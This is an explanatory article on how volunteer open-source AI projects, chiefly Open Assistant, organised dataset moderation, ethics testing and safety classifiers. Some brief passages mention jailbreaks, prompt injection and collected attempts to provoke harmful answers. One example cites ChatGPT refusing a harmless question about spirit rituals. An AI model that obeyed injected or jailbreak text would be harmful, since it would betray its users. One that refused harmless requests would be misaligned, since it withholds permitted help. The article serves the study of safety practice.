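# Safety work in volunteer open-source AI projects: how it was organized, split up and dropped

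## Volunteer AI projects and what their public records show

A volunteer AI project is a group of people, most of them unpaid, who build an AI model or dataset together over the internet and publish it for others to use. Volunteers began building large language models this way in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 through an online service but not download it. That July, some enthusiasts on the chat platform Discord set out to build a copy that anyone could download. Their group became EleutherAI.

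Safety was among the reasons EleutherAI's founders wanted a comparable model open to public study. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), who were members of the group, write in *EleutherAI* that the founders did not want the model's dangers to stay "hidden behind closed doors". Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

Other projects followed. BigScience brought together more than 1,000 researchers in 2021 and 2022 to train BLOOM, a model that writes in many languages. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned images, and later ran Open Assistant, an attempt to build an open chatbot like ChatGPT. BigCode built models that write code. People in all five did safety work, meaning any task meant to reduce harm from a model or dataset, such as moderation, privacy protection, bias testing,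 release rules or alignment research. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, but the groups used the word differently. At Open Assistant it mostly meant getting a model to follow instructions, while at EleutherAI it mostly meant preventing a catastrophe.

Building a model in the open is still unusual. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, studied 1.4 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They found that 98.91% of contributors belonged to the organisation that published the model or to Hugging Face's staff. Some of these insiders were probably volunteers, since a project can add volunteers to its organisation's account. But Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, also describe most open models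 as the work of a team that invites others in only after release. They name EleutherAI and BigScience as exceptions.

### How a project runs

A few founders start a volunteer project and usually become its maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes and assign tasks. Other contributors come and go. As Phang and colleagues described it in 2022, EleutherAI had no formal membership. A piece of work there began with one person who wanted to answer a research question or make a particular model. That person ran the first experiments alone, recruited helpers in the chat once the idea had some momentum, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power. The work might also get its own channel, where anyone could read along and offer help.

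The computing power came from donors, because training a large model takes far more specialised chips than hobbyists own. EleutherAI's donors included the cloud company CoreWeave and Stability AI, and BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Volunteers can also pool their own access to chips. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes an experiment in which volunteers helped train a Bengali language model by running notebooks (ready-made pages of code) that the organisers supplied. The organisers still kept a list of who could join.

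Not everyone in BigScience was a volunteer. Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, interviewed leaders of BigScience and two other groups, and report that Hugging Face hired people for some of BigScience's leading roles. Other leaders kept working on a task until the rest of the group treated it as theirs. Written records may never identify them as the task's owners.

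Volunteers coordinate day to day in a chat server and an issue tracker. An issue is a public entry that reports a problem or proposes a task, with comments below it. Under LAION's guide for Open Assistant contributors, a volunteer picks an issue and comments with a short plan, and a coordinator assigns it. The volunteer then works on a private copy of the code and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files. At least one reviewer responsible for that part of the code has to approve the change before it goes in. The guide also lets anyone take an unassigned task in the "Todo" column by assigning themselves or leaving a comment. Because this second rule doesn't have volunteers wait for a coordinator, two people could plausibly start on the same task.

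### How developers make an assistant

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. Developers produce it by pre-training. They gather text, much of it from the web, and have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) to improve the predictions. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists.

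Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case instructions paired with good replies. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to score answers in line with those rankings. The assistant is then trained on new prompts to give answers that score well.

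Safety work can begin with the data. Volunteers can remove personal data such as names and phone numbers, delete illegal material, or honour requests from people who want their work taken out. In training, the assistant's behaviour depends heavily on the example replies and on the project's instructions to the people who rank replies. If they rank a refusal above a recipe for poison, the assistant learns to refuse. Testers can then measure bias or try to provoke harmful answers. At release, the project decides whether to publish the model and on what terms. A use-restricted licence, for example, lets anyone use the model but forbids listed harmful uses. Once the assistant is running, its operator can moderate users and add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful so that software can block or change them.

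The stage at which a safety measure is applied matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, than for a chatbot on a company's own servers. A safety classifier protects only the people using a service that runs it, and someone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. But if phone numbers are kept out of the training data, they are missing from every copy of the model.

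Warnings and terms of use are the easiest safety work to find because they appear on the model's front page. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) used keywords to identify 265 model documents that discuss ethics and found mostly statements of problems and limits on use. It found few suggestions for reducing risks, and few of those were concrete enough to act on.

### Following one task from proposal to upkeep

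In an invented example, a project is collecting conversations to fine-tune an assistant, and Ana notices phone numbers in some of them. When she opens an issue asking for a filter, the task is *proposed*. Ben comments that he will write the filter and a maintainer assigns him, so he has *claimed* the task. When a maintainer accepts his pull request, he has *delivered*. The filter doesn't protect anybody's privacy until Chloe, who prepares the data for release, runs it. The project has then *put it to use*. Later the project adds languages with other phone number formats, so the task also has to be *maintained* by somebody who keeps updating the filter.

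Work can be duplicated or dropped at any of these points. A task is duplicated when two or more people do it separately for the same purpose, with no plan to compare or combine the results. A task is dropped when it has no traceable result and no recorded decision to stop. If a maintainer writes "we have decided against this" under Ana's issue, the task does not count as dropped, because the decision is on record.

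| Stage | Duplicated | Handed over | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | Dev asks for the same filter in the chat, and each request finds its own volunteer | Ana passes her request to the group in charge of the dataset | Nobody answers the issue |
| Claimed | Dev starts writing a filter without knowing about Ben | Ben runs out of time and Dev takes his place | Ben stays assigned and writes nothing, and others keep away |
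| Delivered | Ben and Dev both submit working filters | Ben shares half-finished code and Dev completes it | Ben's pull request waits for a review that never comes |
| Put to use | Chloe has not seen Ben's filter and runs one of her own | Chloe leaves and shows her successor how to run it | The filter sits in the repository while the data goes out with the numbers in it |
| Maintained | Two teams repair separate copies | Ben finds someone to look after the filter | New formats slip through and nobody fixes it |

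Researchers have measured whether projects are maintained after release for a related kind of work, fairness tools, which are programs that detect or reduce bias in models. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 open-source fairness tools and found only 32% active, meaning that someone had changed the code within the past year. In a companion study of roughly the same tools, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) report that 53% of the projects went inactive within three years. These are stand-alone tools, many of them from companies and universities, and a small finished program may not need a change every year. Still, releasing a tool clearly doesn't ensure that anyone maintains it.

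### What trackers and chats leave out

How much an outsider can reconstruct about a project depends first on where its members talked. EleutherAI worked in public by default. Anyone who joined its Discord server could read everything except a few private channels for administration and moderation, and because members mostly typed and seldom held calls, their discussions remained searchable. BigScience used an invitation-only Slack, a workplace chat service, which non-participants could not read. LAION had a public Discord server but used private threads heavily, and it did much of its research on a second, entirely private server before showing it to the public.

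This comparison comes from Phang and colleagues, who had an interest in the contrast because they were arguing that EleutherAI was the only major lab to do its work mainly in public. Ding and colleagues describe BigScience as open to any interested participant. Both accounts can be true, since BigScience was easy to join by the standards of a research lab, but people who never joined cannot go back and read the discussion. Open Assistant's discussion was scattered in another way. LAION's guide pointed contributors to three separate Discord servers, one for coordinating work and two for wider discussion.

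When activity on an issue stops, it is hard to tell why from the issue alone. The volunteer may have drifted away, as EleutherAI's members reported that volunteers do, or may have moved the discussion to a chat or finished the work in another repository without updating the issue.

A closed issue has not necessarily been fixed. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects*, studied closed issues from 15 software projects built around language models, and warn that trackers can close issues automatically after a long period without activity. Maintainers also close some issues temporarily because other work has higher priority. The assignee field, which names the person responsible for an issue, is often blank. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?*, gathered 24,953 issues from 576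 repositories that accompany AI research papers. Only 5.9% of the repositories assigned issues to anyone. About two thirds of the issues were closed, and 11.79% had drawn no interest from anyone except the person who wrote them. Issues with an assignee were more likely to be closed, though maintainers may well assign the ones they already plan to fix.

Archived web pages are a smaller problem. They often lack dates or the names of the people involved, and without dates it can be impossible to tell which of two similar proposals came first.

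Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / LAION-AI / Open-Assistant issue stats*, an automated third-party tally, lists 118 issues and 90 pull requests. Open Assistant's own tracker numbers issues and pull requests in a single series that runs past 883, so the tally misses most of them. The project had safety tasks, but a reader who relied on the tally might conclude otherwise, because none of its fifteen issue labels, led by "website" and "feature", refers to safety.

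### The nearest published counts

No published study appears to have classified the issues or chats of volunteer AI projects by safety content. The evidence is therefore limited to individual tasks traceable from stage to stage, which cannot establish how often safety work was finished or dropped.

Several similar studies show the problems such a count would face. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, hand-labelled 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 models, including BigCode's StarCoder. Four threads concerned bias or moderation, and the two on moderation were in a category made up largely of complaints that a model was too strict. The sampling lowered the number somewhat, because the researchers excluded pull requests and models whose threads were mainly non-technical or political. More importantly, the threads were written by people using finished models,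 so any record of a volunteer's plan to filter a dataset would be elsewhere.

Studies of issue trackers have a similar gap. Cai and colleagues coded 994 closed issues and put 3.52% under security, including four about privacy, with no category for harmful output. Yang and colleagues sorted 384 issues into 13 categories, from runtime errors to missing datasets, and none was for safety. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) covers issues about safety-related software, from the trackers of 13 fairness libraries, but developers using the libraries reported them. The low numbers don't measure how much safety work volunteers did, because the categories were based on what people reported most often, which was mostly crashes.

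Keyword searches are probably a poor way to find safety work in these projects' public records. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 2.2 million posts from GitHub and Hugging Face and looked for discussions of security. Words such as "vulnerability" appeared in about 1% of them. When the researchers read 100 randomly chosen posts that contained none of their keywords, 18 were about security. Using a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, they estimated that 14% of the whole collection concerned security. Safety work is less clearly defined than security, and people describe it in even more ways, so searching a volunteer project's tracker for "safety" or "ethics" would probably miss at least as much.

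Researchers can use the same methods on public chats. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (Shi, 2021) covers programmers' conversations on an open chat service, 749 analysed by hand and more than 173,000 by machine. The topics studied included coding errors but not safety. A researcher could study EleutherAI's server this way now, but would need someone inside the project to provide access to BigScience's Slack or LAION's private server.

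## Open Assistant: moderating a dataset written by volunteers

Open Assistant was a volunteer project to build a free chatbot that anyone could download and change. Its founders created the code repository on 13 December 2022, according to ecosyste.ms, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On an early recruiting page, the project described itself as "an open replication of ChatGPT" and invited people from two Discord servers, one belonging to LAION and the other to Yannic Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel about AI.

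LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* lists the other founders as Andreas Köpf, the technical lead; Christoph Schuhmann, the organisational lead and a founder of LAION; and Huu Nguyen of the company Ontocord. Contributors worked in teams that coordinated on Discord. According to the AI news site The Decoder, by the first release in April 2023 the project had a team of more than 20 developers, data experts and security experts, plus a moderation and documentation team. Companies donated the computing power, and LAION provided legal input.

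In *Vision & Roadmap*, an early set of slides, OpenAssistant's founders promised a usable assistant in January 2023 and wanted a first version out "while we still have momentum". The roadmap listed "Privacy and Safety" as one of eight main efforts, explained only as "Protecting sensitive data". The plan in the code repository was broader. The founders did not want to train on toxic text, spam or personal information. They also expected some volunteers to be unreliable or even malicious, so they wanted several independent people to vote on every answer.

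Open Assistant's founders built message checking into the website before they opened it to the public. By 4 January, according to *Data Collection MVP*, the project's slides about the first version of the website, labelling messages was one of a volunteer's three main tasks, along with writing replies and ranking them. The founders aimed to start collecting data from the public on 15 January. On 5 February they published an appeal for contributors, *We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023).

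### From a prompt to a finished conversation

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks on the site. They produced OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. A volunteer played either the prompter, who makes a request, or the assistant, who answers it. Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation grew into a tree.

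Volunteers did one small task at a time. They could choose the type of task or let the website pick one at random, weighted towards the types the project needed most.

Each conversation started with a prompt written by a volunteer. Writing prompts was so popular that the project ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Several other volunteers also reviewed and labelled each prompt. If they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the software marked the conversation "aborted low-grade" and ended it. Köpf and colleagues considered this review especially important because several dozen later tasks could depend on a single prompt.

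A prompt that passed entered the "growing" state. The website then asked volunteers for an assistant's reply, a prompter's reply to that, and so on. It sent the new messages to other volunteers for labelling. When a message had several assistant replies, volunteers ranked them from best to worst. The conversation reached its end state once it had enough messages. A moderator could stop it at any point, which put it in the "halted by moderator" state.

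The project adjusted the settings for this process over time. In the version it eventually published, three volunteers reviewed each prompt and reply, three people ranked each set of answers, and the target length for a conversation was nine messages. The software automatically halted a conversation if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages.

When the project exported the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees (78%) were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 were complete, with all their messages written and moderation finished. Köpf and colleagues recommend these for most training.

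### Rules, labels and moderators

LAION's *Guidelines* required volunteers playing the assistant to point out the dangers when giving advice on medicine, law or chemistry, and to mention that a language model can be wrong. They were not to encourage violence or reveal private information about other people. If a prompter seemed to be considering self-harm, they had to withhold information that could help them do it. But they were not supposed to dodge a question unless answering it would break a rule. Köpf and colleagues say they drew on the idea of informed consent. The assistant would usually explain the risks and leave the decision to the user, but would refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content.

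LAION asked prompters not to attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse. This helped keep harmful material out of the dataset. But an assistant learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and if prompters followed these rules, a developer who trained a model on this data alone would probably have few such examples, though plenty of cautious advice.

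Other volunteers then checked the messages against the rules. In the labelling task, a volunteer saw a message with the conversation leading up to it and answered whether the message was spam and whether it contained hate speech, sexual content or personal data. They also rated the message on five-point scales, including one from "violent" to "harmless" and another from "rude" to "polite". The website asked for the full set of labels on every prompt and every assistant's reply, but on only about one in ten of the prompter's later messages. For the rest, volunteers had to fill in only a shorter list.

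| Check | Who raised the problem | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam label | Several volunteers | The software removed the message |
| Label for hate speech, sexual content or personal data | Volunteers | A moderator reviewed the message |
| Red flags | More than four volunteers | The software deleted the reply, or ended the conversation if the message was its first prompt |
| Report on the website or on Discord | Any user | A moderator reviewed the message |
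| Trollboard | The software, from a user's negative labels, reports and down-votes | A moderator looked through that user's messages and could delete all of them |

Some definitions left room for disagreement. Hate speech, for example, meant prejudice against a group protected by the law of Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country, so two volunteers in different countries could follow the rule correctly and label the same message differently.

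Points gave volunteers a reason to care about what others thought of their messages. The website awarded some points for finishing a task and held back a significant share until other users had responded. Volunteers who wrote a reply as the assistant earned more if people ranked it highly and could lose points if people labelled it spam. Public leaderboards showed who had the most points.

The Trollboard, which only moderators could see, put the users most likely to be causing trouble at the top. This helped because there were few moderators and thousands of users. Köpf and colleagues call it effective, though they don't report how many users moderators caught with it. Some volunteers also pasted in answers from ChatGPT, which the rules forbade. The project banned people it caught doing this, deleted their contributions, and searched the dataset for phrases such as "as a large language model".

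### Did moderation remove the toxic messages?

Köpf and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text separately for general toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on an identity, and sexually explicit content. They used it on messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, the languages it supports, and left out incomplete conversations. They then compared the scores of 3,422 messages that volunteers or moderators had deleted with those of 71,359 that had stayed in.

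The deleted messages had higher average scores than the retained ones in all six categories. For general toxicity, the average was 4.625% for deleted messages and 0.988% for retained ones, nearly a fivefold difference. Köpf and colleagues conclude that the moderation was effective. The result is good evidence that people weren't deleting messages at random, but much weaker evidence of how many toxic messages they missed.

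Both averages are low, and they are compatible with very different numbers of missed toxic messages. Suppose that Detoxify gave every toxic message a score of 100% and every other message zero. An average of 4.625% would then mean that about 158 of the 3,422 deleted messages were toxic. Among the 71,359 retained messages, an average of 0.988% would mean about 705 toxic ones, over four times as many as the moderation had removed. These figures aren't estimates of the real numbers, because Detoxify gives many harmless messages a small score above zero, and those scores add up across so many messages. People could have estimated how many toxic messages were missed by rereading a random sample of the retained ones, but Köpf and colleagues report no such check.

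The average for deleted messages may also be low because volunteers deleted some messages for reasons that had little to do with toxicity. They removed some for factual errors or bad grammar, and a wrong language tag was another frequent reason, according to OpenAssistant's description of the dataset. Deleting a message also deleted all the replies below it, however harmless. A deletion is therefore weak evidence that a message was harmful.

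Detoxify would also miss some of the harm the guidelines covered. A polite explanation of how to make a poison doesn't clearly fit any of its six categories, and neither does someone's phone number.

In a separate test on 115,153 messages, Köpf and colleagues compared Detoxify's scores with the volunteers' labels. Each of three human labels (hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate") correlated with at least one Detoxify category, which they take as a sign that people and the program broadly agreed. However, "not appropriate" is an odd measure of toxicity, because the guidelines define it only for prompts, where it means that the prompt lacks a clear request. Some volunteers may have used it in its ordinary sense anyway, so the label probably mixes offensive prompts with confusing ones.

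Köpf and colleagues write that their system is "not infallible", that unsafe content may remain in the dataset, and that anyone who trains a model on it should evaluate the model carefully. They expect their own models to behave unsafely at times and to be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. They therefore recommend using the models only for academic research.

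This was advice, not a condition of use. On the day of the release, Stanley (2023), a core contributor, announced that people could use the dataset for a wide range of purposes, including commercial ones. Hahn, in *OpenAssistant*, reported for the German technology site heise online that most of the models came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and forbids no particular applications.

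The moderation also protected only people who chose the recommended training data. OpenAssistant published the deleted and rejected messages separately, and it mentions no exception for those that volunteers had removed because they contained personal data. The file with all 66,497 trees includes conversations that the software had aborted or a moderator had halted. There was a good reason to share rejected messages, since researchers who study moderation need them. But anyone could still download a "deleted" message, because deletion only kept it out of the recommended training data.

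### Whose values the dataset reflects

The volunteers' judgments shape an assistant through the replies they wrote and how they ranked replies. LAION told volunteers to rank by the guidelines, not by personal belief. But volunteers still had to decide whether a warning was adequate or a joke was rude, and people will differ on that.

The software combined the volunteers' rankings of replies using a variant of Tideman's voting method. It compares replies two at a time and counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results in order, from most to least decisive, and skips any that would make the ranking circular (A above B, B above C, C above A). If two volunteers prefer a blunt answer and a third prefers one with a warning, the blunt answer ranks higher, and a reward model trained on that ranking learns to favour it. The method is a sensible way to keep one eccentric volunteer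 from deciding the result, but it can't correct for a preference that most of the volunteers share.

It therefore matters who the volunteers were. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. These figures appear to come from a survey that the project announced on its Discord server. About 2% of the volunteers (270) answered, and Köpf and colleagues warn that active contributors were more likely to reply. More than 95% of respondents were glad to have taken part, as would be expected of people still following the project's announcements.

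The survey's bias towards active volunteers may be less of a problem here than in most surveys. A small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, so a survey that overrepresents active volunteers could show who wrote a typical message better than a random sample of accounts. If so, the messages and rankings come disproportionately from young men with time to spare and an interest in AI. Köpf and colleagues think the most active users' values are probably overrepresented, but they didn't measure the effect on the models.

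The messages were also unevenly spread across languages. English and Spanish made up 71% of them, and Köpf and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. Esperanto had only 59 messages and Slovak had 19. In a language with only a handful of volunteers, the same few people would have written the messages and reviewed each other's work, which makes three reviews a weaker safeguard than in English.

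The project could still produce an assistant with different values from ChatGPT's. heise online's *OpenAssistant* includes an example from an early version of the paper, a question about rituals for summoning spirits. ChatGPT refused to answer on the grounds that the request was unethical. Open Assistant's model explained that such rituals vary by culture and religion and described what they often involve. The project also gave one of its models some tests of political leaning and found it more balanced than ChatGPT, though it stressed that the result was very preliminary. These comparisons suggest that ChatGPT's refusals were partly due to OpenAI's choices and that other people would choose differently if given the chance, but one question and a few tests are not enough to show whose values the model had learned.

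### Why volunteers finished the checking

Most of the checking the founders planned got done. Volunteers supplied 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message, and more than 10,000 conversations went through the whole process.

The design of the website probably explains a good deal of this. Labelling a message is a small job that doesn't require any programming. If a volunteer labelled ten messages and never came back, the project could still use that work, whereas a half-written filter is code that someone else has to understand before they can finish it. Köpf and colleagues broke the work into single steps partly so that they would lose less data when people left. The software also handed out the tasks and combined the answers, so volunteers didn't have to find out who else was working on a message. If three people reviewed the same one, that was a planned check rather than duplicated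 work.

The checking was also hard to skip. A conversation couldn't grow until volunteers had reviewed its first prompt, so without reviews there would have been no dataset. The founders would have wanted most of this work done even if they hadn't cared about safety. Volunteers flagged hate speech and spam in the same labelling task, and the project needed their rankings, which penalised missing warnings, for its reward model.

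Enthusiasm is another possible explanation, but the 52,159 prompts left in the lottery suggest that it wasn't enough. Volunteers loved writing prompts and produced far more than the project could use. To get the less popular jobs done, the project limited new prompts, steered people towards other tasks, and gave extra points for the laborious work of replying as the assistant. Still, ChatGPT was new, the project had a famous YouTuber behind it, and with 13,500 volunteers perhaps any reasonable system would have worked. Without a second Open Assistant that used a different website, it's impossible to rule this out.

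This approach suited harms that a stranger could spot by reading one message. It was much less suited to questions about the whole dataset, such as whether it contained enough refusals or whether the most active users had skewed it. Thousands of visitors contributing a minute at a time also couldn't build the project's separate safety models. Even message review, which worked well, depended on a small group of moderators for decisions that the software couldn't make. Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* reports that the burden of running moderation teams was among the reasons Kilcher gave for ending the project in October 2023.

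## Open Assistant: the ethics test, the safety models and the project's end

Open Assistant's website handed out message checking as small tasks, so volunteers didn't have to organise it themselves. The rest of the project's safety work had no such system, and each task depended on someone proposing it and someone finding the time to do it.

### A proposal to test the assistant's ethics

The contributor sbmaruf proposed an ambitious task of this kind in issue 883, *An Open Ethics evaluation dataset for Open-Assistant*. The issue probably dates from late January 2023, because Good First Issue's *LAION-AI/Open-Assistant*, a listing of tasks for newcomers, dates issue 879 to 21 January. The text may be a month older, since it refers to the "current" football World Cup, which ended on 18 December. Before posting the issue, sbmaruf discussed the idea with ontocord, a username that matches the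 name of the company of Huu Nguyen, one of the project's founders.

Many people were going to use the assistant, sbmaruf argued, and the project should keep it from repeating biases that its base model had learned. Few datasets dealt with ethics, and sbmaruf knew of no systematic test. The proposal had four parts:

- A dataset of ethical questions. Contributors would search the literature for thought experiments such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Experts would sort the questions by the ideas behind them.
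- An evaluation by people. Volunteers could judge the assistant's answers, and sbmaruf strongly advised against automating this.
- A quick way to retrain the model whenever the evaluation turned up a new bias.
- An "interpretability layer" to show why the chatbot had given a particular answer.

Only the evaluation was suited to crowdsourcing, and it couldn't start until the experts had built the dataset. sbmaruf warned that contributors shouldn't add a question just because it felt right to them, and asked whether the project wanted a utilitarian chatbot, which judges actions by their consequences, or a deontological one, which follows duties. sbmaruf had no training in philosophy and asked experts to join the discussion, but no commenter claimed any expertise in it.

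The interpretability layer was also vaguer than its name suggests. As an example, sbmaruf linked to Perplexity, a search chatbot that cites web pages. Citations help a user check an answer, but they don't show how the model arrived at it, which is what interpretability researchers usually want to know. The proposal called both this layer and the dataset "the hardest part".

The first comments were friendly. One commenter linked a paper on Delphi, a model trained to imitate people's moral judgments, and wondered whether dialogues about ethics would help align a model. Another pointed out that a model trained on ethics data might only learn the expected answers to similar questions. The proposed test has the same problem. If volunteers graded only the assistant's answers to trolley problems, they could learn whether it knew what people consider ethical, but not whether it would act accordingly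 when a user asked for something harmful.

Andreas Köpf, the technical lead, asked whose values to test. Köpf wrote that some cultures have fundamentally incompatible values and that people fight wars over them. Köpf proposed training several assistants, each on data that suited its audience's values. Someone agreed that these conflicts could be that severe, then added, "But I think we are not aiming toward that." The participants never settled what the test's aim was instead.

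This mattered because volunteers can't grade an answer without some idea of what a good one looks like. Even the proposal was one-sided in places. Its example of how a model becomes biased was training on text from "WOKE culture", and plenty of volunteers would have picked a different example. A purely descriptive test could have avoided the dispute by recording whether an assistant tends to reason like a utilitarian or a deontologist and letting users decide which they prefer. The question about the two moralities came close to such a test, but nobody developed it.

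Another commenter wanted interpretability to come first, fearing that without it people would write their own biases into the model while trying to remove what they saw as biases. The worry is reasonable, but this order would have required the project to solve an open research problem before it could have a list of test questions.

A contributor called pdxjohnny then described a related project, Alice, that would let users add their own "ethics" on top of existing software. Someone thanked pdxjohnny and asked, "intersted in helping with our safety pipeline?" The thread contains no answer, and the next comment was "@sbmaruf ping".

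Someone later suggested using a Reddit forum where people describe moral dilemmas and others vote on whether the final action was right, but nobody took this up. It was the most practical suggestion in the discussion, since a volunteer could have collected the posts in a few days. However, sbmaruf's plan called for experts because ethics differs so much between people, and Reddit votes were close to what the plan was meant to avoid.

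Someone eventually asked, "Any progress here?" It was probably Köpf, since the reply was addressed to Köpf. The person who replied had reviewed a few ethics benchmarks and still thought that people had to do the evaluation. The last comment linked to a post on sbmaruf's Twitter account with the words "Here is our latest paper".

It's unclear whether that paper met any part of the proposal, because the comment doesn't include its title or explain the connection. Twitter's post numbers encode the time of posting, and this one corresponds to 3 June 2023, more than four months after the proposal and seven weeks after Open Assistant had opened its chat to the public. Whatever the paper contained, the thread contains no record of a dataset being added to Open Assistant or of its models being evaluated or retrained. The only recorded work is the review of existing benchmarks. Köpf and colleagues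 did test one model for political leaning, but nothing in the thread connects those tests to the proposal.

The ethics test was dropped as an Open Assistant task without anyone deciding to give it up. It drew about fourteen comments over several months, and somebody checked on progress twice, but nobody agreed to write the first ten questions.

### Data for a safety classifier

The "safety pipeline" was a separate effort to detect harmful messages in a running chatbot. On 10 March 2023, *THE OIG DATASET* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) introduced OIG-moderation, a dataset for training safety classifiers. Ontocord released it alongside OIG, a collection of about 43 million instructions, mostly generated by software from existing data. OIG had begun in the Open Assistant working group, and the two projects shared some of their team, so part of Open Assistant's safety work appeared under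 OIG's name.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed an answer to the problem Köpf raised in the ethics discussion. They would label the data by type of harm and let whoever ran a chatbot decide which types to block. An operator could permit sexual content, for example, while blocking attempts to extract personal data. They hoped eventually to adjust the rules by place and by user, with parental controls. This is easier than agreeing on one worldwide standard, but it doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, because somebody still has to decide which messages to label "hate".

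The data included people's attempts to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models, toxic comments that the team had rewritten as instructions, and prompts contributed by LAION's volunteers. For messages about depression, the team started with a public dataset that recorded words without their order, and used a volunteer's grammar-correcting model to turn them into sentences. These would be a poor substitute for real messages if they didn't resemble what people in distress write, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report checking whether they did.

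LAION's GitHub page for the project, *Open Instruction Generalist (OIG) Dataset*, has two versions of the safety data, one with 66,000 examples and a later one with 134,000. Nguyen and colleagues also planned versions in more languages, as well as sample replies explaining why a chatbot wouldn't answer.

Volunteers kept adding data after the announcement. On 16 March, Shahul ES (2023) contributed *Reddit confessions dataset*, a collection for training safety models, to Open Assistant's repository. Each label came with a confidence score, so that developers could leave out the doubtful ones. The contribution is number 2045 in the tracker and refers to issue 2044, which suggests that ES wrote up the task and submitted the finished work at almost the same time, without anyone having to recruit a helper or wait for an expert.

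### Seven safety models

Nguyen and colleagues listed seven safety models in their March announcement. Two volunteers, SummerSigh and shahules786 (presumably Shahul ES), had made three each, and the seventh came from the company Together.

Several of the models are based on ProsocialDialog, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. It contains conversations in which someone writes something problematic, labels for how much caution a reply needs, and "rules of thumb", short statements about what people should or shouldn't do.

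Together's model is the best documented. According to *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, it gives each message one of five labels, from "casual" to "needs intervention". "I want to call in sick" is casual, while "I hate my job and I don't want to go there" possibly needs caution. The model checks both the user's question and the chatbot's answer, and can replace the answer with a notice that the chatbot couldn't respond. Together trained it on the first version of OIG-moderation, for which the company lists only ProsocialDialog and some harmless OIG queries. This is a much narrower mixture than the one Nguyen and colleagues described.

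*SafetyBot*, by shahules786, describes a volunteer model that labels a prompt and also writes rules of thumb, taking the earlier conversation into account. In the example, a user asks how to make a cake and then how to hide a bomb in it. The model labels the second request "needs caution" and adds, "You should try to make a cake that isn't a bomb." That label is one step below the most serious, so an operator who blocked only messages labeled as needing intervention would have let the request through.

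| Model | Maker | Job | Relation to the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-Policy | SummerSigh | Classifies text | Has a smaller version; may overlap with prosocial-classifier |
| T5-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb | SummerSigh | Writes rules of thumb, to judge by its name | Probably overlaps with Safetybot-T5-base |
| BART-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb | SummerSigh | The same, on a different base model | Variant of SummerSigh's T5 model |
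| prosocial-classifier | shahules786 | Classifies text, to judge by its name | May overlap with Safety-Policy |
| Safetybot-T5-base | shahules786 | Labels prompts and writes rules of thumb | Probably overlaps with T5-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb |
| Safetybot-mt5-base | shahules786 | The same, on a multilingual base model | Variant of Safetybot-T5-base |
| GPT-JT-Moderation-6B | Together | Labels questions and answers | Overlaps in purpose, but far larger |

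Models by the same volunteer look like planned variants, probably trained to find out which worked best. *Safetybot-mt5-base* (shahules786, 2023) uses the same two datasets as the T5 version but a multilingual base model. SummerSigh seems to have tried different sizes and designs. *Safety-Policy* (2023) has a smaller version, *Safety-Policy-xsmall*, and *BART-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb* (2023) has a larger one, *Bart-Large-Rule-Of-Thumb*. There is also a reinforcement-learning version of the T5 model, *T5-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb-RM2*.

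The most likely duplicates are Safetybot-T5-base and T5-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb. Two volunteers apparently trained the same kind of base model to write the same kind of rule. They may have agreed to try different approaches, but SummerSigh left several model cards empty or unwritten, so little evidence of a plan remains. Together's model is less clearly a duplicate. The company intended it partly for its own chatbot, and with six billion parameters it needs far more computing power than the volunteers' models. A project with little money might well want a small classifier even if a large one already existed.

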